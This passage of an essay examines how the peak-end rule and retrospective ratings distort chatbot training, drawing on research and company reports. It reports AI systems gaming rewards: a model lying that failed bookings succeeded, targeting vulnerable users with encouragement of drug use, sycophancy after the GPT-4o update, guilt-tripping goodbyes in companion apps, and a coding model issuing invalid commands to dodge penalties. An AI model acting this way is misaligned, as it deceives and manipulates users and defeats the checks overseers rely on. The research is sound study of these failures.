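If response A scores one point higher than response B, there is a 73% chance that annotators prefer A. Meta could control the quality and mix of the annotators' comparisons, but not of clicks from the public.

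Users' behaviour still played a role, though a smaller one. Existing models wrote several candidate replies to real user messages, and Meta added the best to the examples that the next version learned to imitate. To rank the replies, Meta used as extra scores predictions of whether the user would give a thumbs-up and whether they would continue the conversation within ten minutes. This is a weaker form of optimization because it can select only from replies that existing models already write.

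Annotators' preferences can mislead a developer too. The reward model scored version 12 of Meta's chatbot above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons on users' messages, but in only 43.7% on messages from internal testing. When Meta released version 12 to some users, the amount of engagement among active users fell by 2.9%, and the chatbot used far more emojis. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model. They now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

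Seven of the eight versions that Meta released to the public increased engagement. Higher engagement was Meta's stated goal, but people can use a product more without having a better time, so the result doesn't show that users' total experience improved.

### Simulated users who can be won over

An earlier experiment shows most clearly what can happen when a developer does optimize thumbs-ups directly. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had language models play the users and rate a chatbot's replies. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely.

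In each round, the chatbot held thousands of conversations. The researchers then trained it on those with especially good or bad ratings, using a method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, and repeated the process with the updated chatbot. The method needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each conversation, so it suits the data companies collect.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the failure, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. They would presumably have given much lower ratings on the day of travel, when they found out they had no ticket.

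In another setting, users told a chatbot acting as a therapist about urges such as taking drugs or stealing. When every user rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage these urges. Williams and colleagues then reduced the share of users who rewarded encouragement to a minority. Even when only 2% did, the chatbot learned to identify them from their background information and encourage their urges, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice.

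Targeting earns the most reward in such a population, because encouraging everyone would lose the approval of nearly all users and encouraging nobody would miss the extra approval available from a few. Targeting also makes the problem harder to find, since a tester who samples conversations at random will mostly see good ones. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this chatbot and the original.

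Two remedies worked only partly. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data did little to stop the therapy chatbot's behaviour, even when they made up as much as three-quarters of the data, though it improved the chatbot's test scores. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better and stopped the lies about bookings. But the booking chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

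The experiment shows that if ratings have a weakness, this training method will produce a chatbot that exploits it. It can't show how many real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging a drug habit, because the researchers wrote the instructions that made some simulated users do so. It also doesn't test memory of a long experience, since every conversation lasted one or two turns.

### Ratings from real users

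Later research makes the simulated users seem more realistic. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated classifier to search more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated. They were looking for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead the user to act against those values. Examples include Claude confirming a story about persecution or writing a series of messages to a romantic interest.

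Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this kind got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. Where there were signs that the harm had happened, ratings were still above average if users had adopted false beliefs, but well below average if they had acted against their values, for instance by sending a message that Claude had drafted. Many users in the latter group expressed regret. Users apparently gave lower ratings when they had noticed the harm. A user who now believes a conspiracy theory is like Bob in Carroll and colleagues' example, who approves of whatever converted him.

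These comparisons are between different conversations, so they don't show that the same user would have rated a more careful reply lower. Severe cases were also rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations, the most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model of the kind developers use in training. For each of 360 prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into such behaviour, they generated 32 replies and had the preference model choose among them. It chose risky replies about as often as random selection would have. The preference for risky replies seen in users' raw thumbs-ups therefore did not carry over strongly to this model, but the model did little to screen those replies out either.

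### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update unintentionally made the model flatter users, encourage impulsive actions and validate users' doubts and anger. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested individually.

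A simple example shows how that can happen. Suppose the main reward gives a candid reply 8 and a flattering one 6, while the predicted user rating gives them 5 and 9. (These numbers are invented.) If the user rating has a share $w$ of the total weight, the scores are

$$\text{candid: } 8 - 3w \qquad \text{flattering: } 6 + 3w$$

The candid reply ranks higher as long as $w$ is below one-third. Neither raising $w$ from 0 to 0.2 nor slightly weakening the main reward in some other way reverses the order on its own, but the two together may.

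Ratings also affected the decision to release the update. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, so OpenAI relied on the users' response and released it. It later called this the wrong decision. Using the same kind of signal to train a model and to check it is risky, because a flaw in the signal will affect both the training and the check.

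In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Neither account mentions the endings of conversations, and the comparison with goodbyes is Meta's. OpenAI's evidence supports only the broader point that thumbs-ups can favour agreeable replies. Even that is uncertain in this case, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and had changed several things at once, including how the model used new data and its memory of users.

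### Sycophancy without ratings

Ratings can't be the only source of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used three tests to measure sycophancy in three open models at successive stages of training. Most of the sycophancy was present after the models had learned to imitate example answers, before any training on people's preferences. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four.

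In one model, OLMo 3, agreement with users' opinions rose by 2 points during preference training and by another 12 in the next stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check. This suggests that a developer who dropped user ratings could still end up with a sycophantic chatbot.

However, these models learned from prepared pairs of better and worse answers, whereas the GPT-4o update used thumbs-ups from the public. At Meta, users' ratings could also affect a chatbot before preference training began, because predicted thumbs-ups helped to choose the example answers.

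### Training on what users do

A company can also train a model on what users do with its replies. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how the coding company Cursor turned users' responses to its programming model into rewards and produced an updated model as often as every five hours. In tests with users, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.3%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.1%.

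The model also learned to exploit loopholes in its training. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, because this avoided a bad score. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward.

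This is the reverse of the bias at Meta, where the predictor undervalued clarifying questions. Whether a question helps the user depends on the situation, and neither reward captured that. Cursor's problems were relatively easy to spot, because programmers soon notice when work isn't getting done. Flattery may be harder to detect, because a user who leaves a conversation feeling flattered may not notice a problem to report.

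### Goodbyes designed to prevent leaving

Optimizing an AI system for good ratings creates an incentive to make conversations end pleasantly, while optimizing it for time spent creates an incentive to prolong them. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with an AI character, respond when a user says goodbye.

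For the paper "Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions", researchers had a language model chat briefly with characters on six companion apps and then say it was leaving, 200 times on each app. On five of the apps, 37% of the replies to these goodbyes used emotional pressure. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Some replies complained that the user was leaving too soon, and others begged the user to stay. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on mental wellness, produced no such replies.

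The researchers then tested the tactics on 1,161 adults, who chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. They could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read a short exchange ending in one of these replies and said how likely they would be to stop using the app. The neutral reply was slightly different in this experiment.

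| Reply to the goodbye | Extra seconds | Extra messages | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| "Grabs" the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that it is too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Begs the user to stay | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people in the conversation. Curiosity explained the effect of the hint, and anger explained some of the extra messages after the other tactics. People did not stay because they were enjoying the conversation. In a sample of those who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

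Begging and grabbing left a much worse impression than a neutral goodbye, as the peak-end rule would suggest of an unpleasant ending. But the hint kept people longest and did not significantly increase their intention to quit, so a company that tracked both engagement and complaints could easily choose it. The participants who stated their intentions had only read an exchange and never found out what the "one more thing" was, so the hint might do more damage if it repeatedly led to nothing.

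De Freitas and colleagues did not have the apps' training data. They point out that the companies profit from longer conversations, but the replies could also come from instructions to the characters or from fiction in the models' original training text. Training on Meta's prediction of whether a user will continue within ten minutes could produce such replies, since a hint of something left unsaid would probably score well, but Nie and colleagues do not report that this happened.

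### Has any system traded the middle for the ending?

A real case of evening C would be a system that learned to produce better endings, or better memories, while the rest of the experience got worse. A brief search found no study showing this.

Williams and colleagues showed that training on ratings can produce manipulation, at least with simulated users, and the 2022 studies found signs that later turns carry extra weight in people's ratings of conversations. Together, these findings suggest but do not show that a chatbot trained on such ratings would sacrifice the middle of a conversation. Experiments have also shown that chatbots can plant false memories of a video, but those chatbots were not trained to do so for better ratings.

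The way these systems were trained may be one reason nobody has seen the full pattern. Meta kept the earlier part of each conversation fixed and trained the chatbot only on its next reply. That can make each reply more flattering, but it doesn't reward the chatbot for a dull opening that makes a later reply look good. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps. Training became unstable, and they found no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with short conversations.

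Longer training could change this. Jackson and colleagues expect coding models to work for hours between responses from the user, who will then judge a complete result. They welcome this as clearer feedback, and it may well be for code, since the user mostly cares whether the program works. But a single judgement at the end of a long conversation with a companion or tutor could miss much more.

Testing for the pattern would be fairly simple in principle. Researchers could train one chatbot on ratings given after whole conversations and another on ratings given throughout, then have new users rate conversations with each, both during and afterwards. If the first chatbot got better final ratings but a lower total for the ratings given during conversations, that would be direct evidence of a pattern that has so far only been inferred.

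### What models can't learn without users

A developer who responded to these problems by ignoring users and letting another AI model judge the replies would lose useful information. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took 1,000 cases from real conversations in which a user had objected to a reply, and asked two models to improve the reply with and without seeing the objection. The larger model fixed the problem in 70% of cases without the user's comment and 89% with it. The smaller model fixed it in 26% and 53% of cases, respectively.

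A model that has seen a complaint will naturally address it more often. An AI judge decided whether it had, and the judge's verdicts on these real cases agreed only weakly with a human's. The result is more convincing for 2,000 replies in which the researchers planted a known error, such as reversing a cause and its effect. On those replies, the judge agreed well with human checks, and simulated feedback raised the larger model's success rate from 86% to 96% and the smaller one's from 43% to 78%.

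Don-Yehiya and colleagues then looked at the real cases in which only the version written with the user's comment had fixed the problem. A strong AI judge, which could also call a tie, picked the corrected version just 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. Replacing users with such a judge would often discard the correction.

All of this feedback was written criticism, and the researchers had filtered out praise. A user who writes that a recipe leaves out the baking time tells the developer what to fix, whereas a thumbs-down on the same recipe shows only that something was wrong. A thumbs-up after a friendly goodbye may not show that the recipe worked.

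## Whether the lived moments or the remembered verdict should count

Suppose a chatbot developer had an honest rating from every user at every moment of a conversation, and an honest rating of the whole conversation afterwards. If a change to the chatbot raised one rating and lowered the other, the developer would still have to decide whether the change was an improvement. More accurate measurement wouldn't help, because both ratings would already be accurate and they measure different things.

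### The case for the moments

Kahneman at first thought the moments were what mattered. *Objective happiness* (Kahneman, 1999) defined a person's objective happiness over a period as the average of how good or bad each moment felt. The feelings are subjective, but a fixed rule combines them, so people can be wrong about how happy they have been.

Kahneman and Riis describe a music lover who listens to a long symphony on a disc with a scratch near the end that makes a shocking noise. The noise could ruin only the memory of the half hour of music the listener had already enjoyed, though people often say that such an ending "ruined the whole experience".

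They also point out that people remember little of their lives. If a moment lasts up to three seconds, a waking day contains about 20,000 of them, and nearly all are forgotten. A judgement based on memory therefore leaves out most of what the person lived through.

The argument is also persuasive for whole countries. Kahneman and Riis compare a country whose people are dissatisfied with their lives but consistently cheerful with one whose people are satisfied but usually sad or angry. They expect most people to think that the cheerful country is better off. They suspect that a similar mismatch between mood and life satisfaction explains why the French report much lower life satisfaction than Americans. The French also described their health as worse, although they lived three years longer. When Kahneman and Riis wrote, nobody had collected the momentary ratings needed to test their explanation.

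### Can every moment go on one scale?

According to Kahneman and Riis, adding up moments makes sense only if people can tell good moments from bad ones and rank them by intensity, and if different people's ratings are comparable. They also assume that the order of the feelings doesn't matter and that every moment counts equally.

To meet these conditions, a person has to put a headache, a pang of guilt and a beautiful piece of music on the same scale. Kahneman and Riis admit that this may be too much to ask. As one alternative, they suggest asking whether people want their current situation to continue or end, since humans and other animals constantly make that choice and must have some way of weighing unlike feelings. The philosopher Alexandrova (2005) objects in *Subjective Well-Being and Kahneman's 'Objective Happiness'* that people can enjoy something without wanting it to continue. For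 example, someone may find a drug's high pleasant and still want to escape it.

The difficulty of combining unlike feelings is smaller when the experiences are similar, as two colonoscopies are. Some comparisons also don't depend on the distance between points on the scale. If one group spends a larger share of its time than another at 6 or above, at 5 or above, and so on for every level, it is better off no matter how large the step from 5 to 6 is. Life-satisfaction surveys have the same problem, because respondents must combine the unlike feelings themselves.

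### Does the order matter?

Kahneman and Riis think that people who say order matters are usually thinking of events, not feelings. Winning \$1,000 one month and \$1 million the next is better than winning the million first, because the smaller prize would hardly be exciting after the million. The ratings already reflect that weaker excitement. If the prize after the million were larger, perhaps \$100,000, it might feel as good as the \$1,000 would have on its own. The two sequences would then contain the same feelings in a different order, and Kahneman and Riis find it reasonable to call them equally good.

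Likewise, they see no reason to care whether a 60-year-old woman was happier in her thirties or her forties, if all anyone knows is that she was much happier in one decade than the other.

The philosopher David Velleman argues in *Well-Being and Time* (1991) that how well a life goes depends partly on how its parts are related, which a sum of separate moments leaves out. Two people might each have ten years of marital trouble followed by contentment. One divorces, marries someone else and regards the ten years as a waste. The other stays, and the couple's troubles become the foundation of a happy marriage. Even if both felt the same throughout, Velleman would say that the second life went better, because later events gave the bad years a point.

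On this view, nobody can judge the 60-year-old woman's life from two levels of happiness without knowing what happened to her and whether the bad decade led to anything. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, also sees philosophical problems with ignoring order and giving every moment equal weight.

Velleman's argument concerns how good a life is, not how much pleasure it contains, so someone can accept it and still measure pleasure by adding up moments. It has little bearing on a colonoscopy, where the fifth minute of pain doesn't give the fourth a purpose. It also supports the peak-end rule less than it seems to, because Velleman thinks an ending matters through its connection with what came before. The peak-end score ignores that connection, so a wonderful last moment counts the same whether the evening led up to it or the host just added it.

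### What a momentary rating leaves out

*Back to Kahneman* (2024) argues that adding up ratings also requires them to capture every relevant aspect of how each moment felt, and requires the episode to be fully independent of any others with which someone might combine it. It argues that episodes meeting both conditions may be hard to find.

Alexandrova objects that some relevant information arrives only later. In an example she takes from the philosopher L. W. Sumner, a woman is happy with a partner who is secretly using her. When she finds out, she may decide that those years were happy but her life wasn't going well, or that she wasn't really happy. Her anger will lower her ratings from then on, but the high ratings from the earlier years will stay in the total.

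People may also reject a feeling on moral grounds. Someone who was delighted by a rival's failure might later feel ashamed and decide that the delight was not part of being happy. Alexandrova thinks this person is judging the earlier delight and not just feeling bad now. A defender of momentary ratings could reply that the shame is unpleasant and so lowers the total, but she thinks this reply leaves out the person's judgment.

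She says only that a measure of well-being should let people revise their judgements, not that they must. She also doesn't think that hindsight changes how people felt in the past. The deceived woman did enjoy those years, and a researcher who wanted to know only how she felt at the time would be right to use her original ratings.

For this reason, Alexandrova thinks the right measure depends on the situation. In a painful medical procedure, avoiding unnecessary pain may matter so much that total experience is the correct standard. In courts and prisons, fairness may matter more than how anyone feels. When a government decides whether disabled people need more social workers, their feelings count alongside their dignity and autonomy. Deciding which kind of case it is requires a moral judgement, and she thinks the people whose lives are in question should have a say.

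### A holiday nobody will remember

Memories can also bring pleasure or pain. In *The riddle of experience vs. memory*, Kahneman (2010) asked his audience to imagine that at the end of their next holiday, all their pictures would be destroyed and a drug would erase their memories of the trip. He then asked whether they would still choose the same holiday.

Anyone who would choose differently has revealed something about how much they value memories. Let $L$ be the enjoyment during a holiday and $M$ the value of remembering it. Suppose someone prefers a mountain trek to a week on the beach, but would switch to the beach if they were going to forget everything. Then

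$$M_{\text{trek}} - M_{\text{beach}} > L_{\text{beach}} - L_{\text{trek}} > 0$$

If the beach would be 20 points more enjoyable at the time, the trek is the better choice only if its memories are worth over 20 points more than those of the beach.

The pleasure of looking back on an experience belongs in the total pleasure it brings, so choosing an experience for its memories need not involve the conflict Kahneman describes between the experiencing self and the remembering self. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin give the example of a safari in Kenya followed by evenings of slides and storytelling. Someone who picks a trek because they will enjoy looking back on it may be choosing the larger total. The conflict arises only if they give the memories more weight than the pleasure those memories will bring.

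Kahneman suspected that people often do this. He described a three-week trip to Antarctica as the best holiday he had ever had, but estimated that in the four years since, he had spent only about 25 minutes remembering it. Looking through his pictures would have added another hour. At 16 waking hours a day, three weeks contain 336 hours. Even with an hour and a half of remembering, each minute of it would have to be

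$$\frac{336}{1.5} = 224$$

times as enjoyable as a minute of the trip to contribute as much.

This calculation counts only time spent deliberately remembering. A holiday can also bring friends closer or change how someone thinks of themselves, and these effects continue when nobody is thinking about the trip. They could raise many later momentary ratings, so a complete total would include them. Still, Kahneman's estimate makes it hard to believe that replaying the memories could make up for three unpleasant weeks.

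### How much pain is a memory worth?

Kahneman reports in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* that most people seem indifferent to the pain of an imaginary operation if a drug will make them forget it. Shardlow, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Discounting past experience and the utility of memory* by asking people to choose between more pain and a painful memory.

In the first experiment, 325 adults imagined having one of two forms of a brain disease. One form required an hour of intensely painful radiation that the patient would remember after a night's sleep, and the other required ten hours that the patient would never remember. The treatments worked equally well. Some participants imagined that the treatment was over, and others that it was still to come. Each participant said either which news they hoped to hear or which patient they would rather be.

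| Share preferring the ten forgotten hours | Which news they hoped for | Which patient they would rather be |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment already over | 41% | 27% |
| Treatment still to come | 14% | 10% |

Someone who adds up moments should prefer ten hours of forgotten pain to one hour of remembered pain only if the memory is worse than nine more hours of the pain. Few people preferred the ten hours when the treatment was ahead of them, but many did when it was behind them, even though the total experience is the same whether the treatment is past or future.

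People seem to discount pain partly because it is over, whereas a memory can still trouble them. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that a judgement made afterwards deserves special authority. A judgement made in advance may also be distorted, because people dread pain and may expect to dread ten hours of it more than one.

In the second experiment, Shardlow and colleagues asked 89 adults which news they hoped to hear about a past treatment. The remembered hour was preferred by 47% and the ten forgotten hours by 33%, while 20% had no preference. The researchers then asked how much longer the preferred treatment would have to be before people changed their minds.

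Among those who preferred the ten forgotten hours, about 60% switched by the time the treatment reached 25 hours. If they were weighing pain against memory, they thought remembering one hour was about as bad as 9 to 24 extra hours of pain. About a quarter of this group, or 8% of all participants, would not switch even at 100 hours. So complete indifference to forgotten pain seems uncommon, at least when people have to compare amounts.

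Others valued the memory itself. About a quarter of those who preferred the remembered hour said they would never switch to the forgotten treatment, even if both lasted ten hours. Some participants said they did not want to forget parts of their lives, even bad ones. An optimizer that erased an unpleasant memory to please these people would take away something they wanted to keep.

Both experiments used imaginary pain, so they don't show how people would value pleasure. Shardlow and colleagues describe other research in which people gave up pleasant experiences to protect a good memory, or gave up money for a chance to recall happy events. The differences between participants are probably the most useful finding, because no single way of weighing an experience against the memory of it would suit everyone.

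### Kahneman's change of mind

Kahneman's early work treated memory mostly as a source of error. As Alexandrova documents, he wrote in 1999 that policy should try to increase objective well-being, not people's satisfaction, and in 2000 that objective happiness was only one constituent of a good life. By the time of his chapter with Riis, he had explicitly abandoned the view that satisfaction was just a flawed measure of objective happiness. Their reasons were that people make decisions based on their memories and "care deeply about the narrative of their life".

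"I gradually became convinced that people don't want to be happy," Daniel Kahneman told the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz* in 2018, as Conversable Economist's *Daniel Kahneman: People Don't Want to Be Happy* (2019) reports. "They want to be satisfied with their life." According to Quartz's *A Nobel Prize-winning psychologist says most people don't really want to be happy*, his research found that spending time with friends was a very effective way to feel good, but people with long-term goals don't necessarily make time for it.

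In a 2022 interview, he said that his theory of well-being didn't match what people wanted for themselves, which he found extremely awkward. He had given up on happiness as the whole solution but hadn't adopted life satisfaction in its place. He said he was baffled and had moved on to other problems.

What people want is relevant to what is good for them but doesn't determine it. The economist Paul Dolan, who was in the audience at that interview, pointed out that people are often wrong about how they will feel, so their goals may not be the best standard. He had asked a few hundred students to choose between life satisfaction and day-to-day happiness, and 40% chose happiness.

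Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin had made a similar point about choices in 1997. They suspected that addicts who don't regret their addiction may be remembering intense pleasures and giving too little weight to long periods of mild pain. If so, the addicts' approval is poor evidence that the addiction was good for them. But Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin did not conclude that others should decide for people. They thought there were better arguments against interference, such as the value of freedom and the danger that those in power will abuse it.

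### Was it bad, or was it worth it?

Much of the disagreement comes from treating every retrospective rating as the same kind of judgement. In another of Alexandrova's examples, a mountaineer looking back on a gruelling expedition may decide that it was as good as life gets, even knowing exactly how cold and tired everyone was. No record of momentary ratings could prove this judgement wrong, because it isn't a claim about how the moments felt.

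Some men in the cold-water experiment remembered less discomfort from the longer trial, and their own meter readings showed that they were wrong. But they were judging how much the trial hurt, not whether it was worthwhile. A person's judgement should therefore carry great weight on whether an experience was worthwhile, and much less on its pain or length.

This distinction also helps answer whether choosing the longer pain is irrational. Broome opposes adding pain to improve the memory of an experience. He compares his position with the common view that parents have a duty not to create a child whose life would be full of pain, but no duty to create one who would enjoy life. Both positions rest on the principle that pain is bad whoever has it, whereas pleasure matters only to people who exist and want it.

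Jane Beardman's response seems more useful here. She says the answer depends on *why* people prefer the milder ending. Someone who picks the longer trial in the belief that it hurt less has made a mistake, and the kind thing is to correct it. Someone who knows it hurt more but wants a better memory is making a trade, which may be sensible if the extra pain is slight. Someone else might care that bad things end gently. Broome's principle explains why a surgeon shouldn't add pain on her own initiative, but it gives her little reason to refuse a patient who understands the trade and asks for it.

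### Which self should a machine serve?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell discusses Kahneman's two selves in *Human Compatible* (2019), a book about designing AI systems to serve human preferences. If people's preferences during an experience conflict with their preferences afterwards, it isn't obvious which a machine should satisfy.

Russell proposes that machines should learn people's objectives instead of pursuing fixed ones, and should remain uncertain about what those objectives are. Wright (2023), in *Humanity Compatible*, explains that this gives a machine an incentive to ask for guidance before acting. The preferences Russell has in mind are about complete future lives, so they can include the moments, the memories and the order in which things happen. A machine that served them would not have to add up momentary ratings or maximise retrospective ones.

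The machine would still have to work out what those preferences are. If it learned from people's choices, it would often be learning from their memories. A machine that observed the cold-water experiment, for example, might infer that most men like an extra half minute of pain. To avoid this mistake, it would need data on how people remember pain and how they choose when they can compare both trials. If it were uncertain about people's objectives, it would at least have a reason to check.

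Wright, who draws on Kant's moral philosophy, gives the example of someone who refuses a treatment because they fear the pain, although they know it would be good for them overall. Wright worries that a machine that aims to satisfy preferences might conclude that the person "really" wants the treatment and manipulate them into having it. Wright thinks the machine should first respect the refusal and then help the person overcome the fear.

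Making one procedure end more gently so that a patient agrees to the next could be either help or manipulation. Discussing a gentler procedure openly with the patient would help them act on their own judgement. Secretly prolonging the procedure would change their decision by changing what they remember, even if the new decision was a good one.

### Endings arranged for the rating

People often have good reasons to value an ending. In 2018, Kahneman told the economist Tyler Cowen on the podcast Conversations with Tyler that endings are especially important when people are pursuing a goal, because reaching it or missing it colours the whole experience. A student who solves a problem after an hour of struggle is right to think better of that hour, because the struggle led to the solution.

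A tutoring program could earn a similar rating by ending a confused hour with an easy problem and some praise. The student would enjoy the last few minutes, but the easy problem has nothing to do with the earlier confusion, so it gives the student no reason to think better of the whole hour. The value people place on good endings therefore justifies helping students solve the problem that confused them, but not adding an ending only to raise the rating.

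One way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether people would keep their verdict if they knew how they had reached it. A verdict is informed if the person knows what happened, including why the experience ended as it did, and still holds it. It is steered if someone has arranged the experience or the memory to produce it, and the person would change their mind on learning this. The first student would have nothing to revise, but the second might well reconsider a five-star rating after learning that the program chose the easy problem to raise ratings.

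An arranged ending doesn't always mean the verdict was steered. A patient who knows that an extra minute of mild discomfort adds pain and asks for it anyway has an informed preference for a better memory. If told about the extra time, some patients in the colonoscopy trial would probably have kept their milder verdict, and others wouldn't have.

However, telling people afterwards how their judgment was steered doesn't always lead them to reject it. Bob, whom an AI system turned into a conspiracy theorist, could learn exactly what the system had done and still approve, because it had changed the standards he used to judge it. Alexandrova describes a more familiar case, a group of women whose upbringing persuaded them that education was unnecessary or even harmful. They had thought carefully about their lives and found nothing wrong. Their approval was sincere, but other people had shaped it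 by limiting what they knew and wanted.

When someone approves of an experience afterward, it matters whether they would also have approved beforehand and whether they had a real chance to learn about the alternatives. Someone who benefits from the approval, such as a company paid according to its ratings, is badly placed to decide that an earlier objection doesn't count.

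## Ratings that are harder to distort

Whichever verdict should count, a developer needs ratings that an optimizer can't easily inflate. Raters forget, they don't yet know how things will turn out, and the party they are rating may be trying to influence them. A method that fixes one of these problems often doesn't fix the others.

### Asking at random moments

A host who knows that guests will fill in a rating card as they leave has a reason to spend the budget on the end of the evening. Suppose someone instead asks each guest "How is it now?" at one randomly chosen moment. For evening C, with its nine dull moments and wonderful ending, the expected answer is the true average of 3.7, well below the 6 that evening A would get. Guests don't have to remember or combine anything, so random prompts remove both forgetting and the extra weight on peaks and endings.

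The obvious cost is the interruption. Moon, Melhart and colleagues (2026), in *PREFAB*, a paper about how people label their own emotions, note that questions during a game or a lesson can break the concentration that the activity depends on. A company with many users doesn't have to ask any of them often, though. If momentary ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, 1,000 people answering one question each about each of two versions would measure the difference between them to within about

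$$1.96 \times 2 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{1000}} \approx 0.18 \text{ points}$$

An average doesn't reflect how long an experience lasted, so a host could still raise it by ending the evening right after the best moment. Multiplying the average by the time spent fixes that, but it would also credit an app for keeping someone an extra hour at an enjoyment of 1, even if they would otherwise have spent that hour at 4. Prompting people to rate their enjoyment throughout the day, inside and outside the app, would show the loss but reduce their privacy somewhat.

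The timing of the prompts also has to be unpredictable to the optimizer. If a chatbot can work out when a question is coming, it can be charming just beforehand, so a separate system should choose the times. Even then, the optimizer is rewarded for anything that raises the ratings. It could drive away unhappy users, encourage people to rate generously, or change their standards, as the system in Carroll and colleagues' example changed Bob's. Experience sampling is a well-tested way to measure feelings, but using it as a safeguard in AI training is still a proposal.

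### Asking a better question

Rewording the question is easy and can make ratings harder to distort. In the four-week happiness study, people's best and last single moments had no detectable extra weight in their answers when they were asked about their average response to the prompts.

Developers could also train the raters. Most programs that learn from people's preferences are built on the assumption that a person comparing two episodes adds up the rewards in each, contrary to the peak-end rule. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether training could make people's choices fit this assumption. Participants learned a simple driving game with points for various events, then chose between pairs of routes. Ten people who had learned to add up the points followed that rule more closely than ten who had learned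 only the game. In a further experiment, the training carried over to a new game with different points. Changing only the wording of the question had a less reliable effect, significant in some settings but not in others.

Although the adders followed their instructions more closely, the reward function learned from their answers performed comparatively poorly in the first game. The task was also much easier than judging one's own experience, because participants knew what every event was worth. The routes in each pair are assumed to be equally long, so the results provide little evidence about duration neglect.

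Specific questions can at least show what a favourable rating reflects. In an experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose one to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one. These people were especially likely to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely than people who chose another chatbot to say that their choice had given the most useful advice. A developer who recorded only the choices could easily take them as evidence of good advice, when they may instead reflect feeling understood.

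Written comments may also contain information that an overall score leaves out. For *The signal is the ceiling*, Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026) had language models read the comments in about 10,000 surveys of baseball fans and predict each fan's score from 0 to 10. The best set-up came within one point 69% of the time. In their earlier work on the same surveys, 86% of the large errors were underestimates, mostly for fans who complained about queues, parking or exits but still gave the game a high score. The researchers, who work for a data company, connect this to the peak-end rule. That is plausible, but nobody recorded how the fans felt during the game, and language models tend to give complaints too much weight.

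### Asking more than once

An overnight wait removed people's preference for boxes with a good beginning, so surveying them at only one time can be misleading. Asking at two or three delays shows which part of a judgment lasts. If the developer picks the delay at random for each user, the optimizer also can't be tuned to one particular delay.

*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) illustrates what a second measurement adds. People who had one session with a chatbot were less distressed than a control group after seven days. After a month, their distress had fallen by 9.84 points since the start, against 7.26 in the control group, which was a smaller advantage than at seven days. This shrinkage is uncertain, because the two groups' further improvement did not differ significantly among the 150 people who answered both times. Participants rated their current distress, so the ratings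 didn't depend on remembering the session accurately.

If people wait before giving a retrospective rating, the good mood from a pleasant goodbye wears off. But they also forget details, and advertising and general beliefs have more time to replace what they have forgotten.

### Replaying the episode

If raters forget the middle of what they are judging, letting them watch it again could help. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, took this approach with people judging simulated machines, such as a lunar lander. Raters saw two short videos side by side and indicated which showed better behaviour. The videos looped endlessly, and raters had no time limit. Bewley and Lecue chose this design partly because they expected the peak-end rule to distort judgements of anything that unfolds over time.

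They hoped only to "partially mitigate" the effect, and they didn't compare looping videos with videos shown once, so nobody knows how much looping helped. Looping should keep raters from forgetting what they saw, and showing the videos together avoids favouring whichever came second. But raters still have to combine what they see into one judgement. The students in the 1992 study, for example, neglected duration even though they had every discomfort rating in front of them.

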